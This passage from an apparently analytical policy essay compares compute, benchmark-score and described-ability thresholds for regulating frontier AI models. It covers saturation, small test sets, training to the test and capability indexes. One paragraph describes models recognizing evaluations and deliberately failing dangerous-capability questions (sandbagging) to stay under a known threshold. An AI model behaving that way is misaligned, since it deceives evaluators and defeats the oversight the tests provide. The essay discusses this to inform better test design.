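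xAI published no numerical limits in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It now decides whether a risk is acceptable by making "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. This is a more sensible way to interpret a test, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance what result would stop a release.

The new laws may encourage this kind of change. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. From January, New York will be able to fine them up to $1 million for a first failure to do so and up to $3 million for later ones. A missed number is much easier to detect than a failure to keep a promise of overall judgement. xAI may have had other reasons, but enforcing companies' own thresholds gives them a motive to keep those thresholds vague. California does require large developers to publish a justification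 within 30 days of any material change.

### How scores go wrong

Once a test is saturated, the score hardly changes as models improve. A standard formula for the chance that a model gets a question right shows why:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* = 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 88% as its ability goes from equal to the difficulty to 2 units above it. The same improvement from 5 to 7 units above raises the score only from 99.3% to 99.9%. A developer can't usefully set a trigger in that upper range, although the dangerous level of ability may be there.

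Small tests create a similar problem even when scores are well below the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of 41 research bugs (78%). If the threshold had been 80%, fixing one more bug would have put the model over it. With so few tasks, a model that scores 78% might score anywhere from about 65% to 91% on a larger set of similar tasks.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a specific benchmark. Public benchmark questions posted online end up in training data, and a company that knows which benchmark matters can train its model on similar material without copying any questions. The model's score then rises faster than its general ability. The inflated score would trigger precautions too early if the benchmark tests dangerous knowledge, and would make the model look safer than it is if the benchmark tests honesty or refusal.

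A safety trigger can create the opposite incentive too. Companies normally work hard to get high scores, but if a high score brings expensive duties, they have a reason to try less hard. They could do this without cheating, perhaps by giving the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or less time to think. Epoch AI found no sign of faster progress on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, although three other measures showed clear acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, but one possible reason is that models do worse under conditions they haven't trained for. A developer could choose such conditions for a safety test.

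xAI acknowledged that a model may also change its behaviour, intentionally or not, when it recognizes a test. It could act more honestly than usual, or deliberately fail questions about dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. A score threshold is especially vulnerable because the model only has to stay on the right side of a known number. Testers can look for sandbagging by retraining the model or examining its internal workings, but they then have to rely on expert judgement again.

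Finally, a good score may not mean that the model can do the job, as the open-ended tests of AI research showed.

### Capability indexes as a middle course

A capability index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. Such indexes are also based on the formula above. An analyst estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks. Epoch AI built one such index from mathematics benchmarks and, as a final step, rescaled it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.

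When models saturate one benchmark in an index, the analyst can add a harder one and keep the same scale. Training on one set of questions also raises the overall index score less than the score on that set. Most importantly for automated research, an index can show how fast models are improving. Anthropic's doubling test requires a measure of this, and neither compute nor a single pass mark can provide one.

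But an index only measures what its benchmarks cover. The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have focused their training. An index that included more laboratory work or long-term planning might rise more slowly. An index's score also depends on assumptions about how hard the hardest questions are, as METR found when it estimated Anthropic's speed-up.

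Nobody knows what index score a model that can replace a research staff would have, so a law that required the strictest precautions at, say, 180 points would be largely arbitrary. An index is more useful for deciding when to test a model thoroughly. A rule could require full tests whenever a model scores 5 points higher than the last model its developer fully tested. At 15 points a year, this would mean testing about every four months, and more often if progress sped up.

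The EU could adopt a rule like this without rewriting the AI Act, since the Commission has the power to add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold. An index would help with distilled models in particular, because it would measure their abilities even if they took little compute to train.

### Comparing the three kinds of threshold

| | Training compute | Fixed benchmark score | Described ability, such as "highly capable" |
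|---|---|---|---|
| When can it apply? | Before training | Once a version of the model can take the test | After long tests or months of data, unless the developer relies on a forecast |
| Who can check it? | Regulators with the developer's records, and outsiders roughly | Anyone with the model and the questions | Mainly the developer and the evaluators it admits |
| How can a developer avoid it? | Distillation, or more computation at run time | Weak testing, or training to the test | A generous judgement, or new wording |
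| How soon does it date? | Within a few years | Often within a year or two | Slowly, though the tests behind it date quickly |
| How close is it to the harm? | Distant | Partial, depending on the test | Closest |

In the table, the thresholds that are easier for outsiders to check are generally further from the harm. The one closest to the harm depends most on the company's own judgement. This is partly unavoidable, because judging whether a model can do a research team's work is much more complicated than counting the operations used to train it.

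Thresholds that describe an ability go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. "Could replace the whole research staff" will mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, whereas 10²⁵ FLOP already means something different from what it meant in 2023. Ability thresholds can still be hard to keep fixed in practice. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research three times in 2026, and most of the changes concerned how to recognize the ability or what to compare it with.

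The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a US executive order of 2 June requires a classified process for deciding which models count as covered frontier models. There may be good reasons to keep the details of a test for hacking ability secret, but if the threshold is secret too, the public can't tell whether officials have applied it consistently to rival companies.

If a government could use only one kind of threshold to decide when to require expensive security or delay a model, a described ability would be the best choice despite its problems. A compute threshold would burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and a fixed benchmark score would soon need replacing. For deciding who must carry out tests, compute is better because it is known early, cheap to measure and hard to dispute.

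### Compute decides who tests, ability decides what follows

Anthropic used a layered design in version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025. It ran the full set of tests on a model if automated tests in risky fields showed progress equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The results of the full tests, not the amount of compute, then determined which safeguards the model needed.

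The trigger was relative to an earlier model, so it didn't become outdated as a fixed FLOP threshold would. If effective compute grows 9× a year, as in Anthropic's later example, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, so the six-month rule would normally apply first. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold increase would take less than four months and would normally apply first instead. Anthropic also let its Responsible Scaling Officer order full tests at any time, which was useful if a model's abilities had improved in ways the automated tests missed.

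Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly aims to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, without imposing requirements on less capable ones.

The three laws also work in two steps. Compute determines which companies have to assess their models, but those companies then largely decide which abilities call for precautions. In California, OpenAI could use its threshold of a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic its threshold of a doubling, and both could comply. A stronger law would keep compute for the first step but define some of the ability levels itself, or have an outside body define them.

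Suppose such a law required full tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and strict security for any model that could replace a research staff. A company trains two models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. One can do the staff's work and the other is a mediocre chatbot. Both must be tested, but only the first needs the security. Another company distills a third model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is nearly as good as the first, but the law doesn't require it to be tested. To cover it, the law would need another basis for requiring tests, such as a high score on a capability index or a power like the Commission's to designate models.

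Testing ability only after training also creates a timing problem, because the strongest security takes years to build. The compute estimate could help because it is available before training. A developer planning a run far above the compute threshold could be required to show that it is preparing for the model to reach the next ability level, without yet having to meet that level's full requirements.

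A test based on the rate of progress needs a different second layer because it applies to a company rather than a single model. California's law already identifies companies as well as models, so a compute threshold could determine which companies had to report their progress. Those companies could include dated scores on a common index in the summaries they already send the state about internal use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials could compare companies without automatically revealing the scores to competitors.
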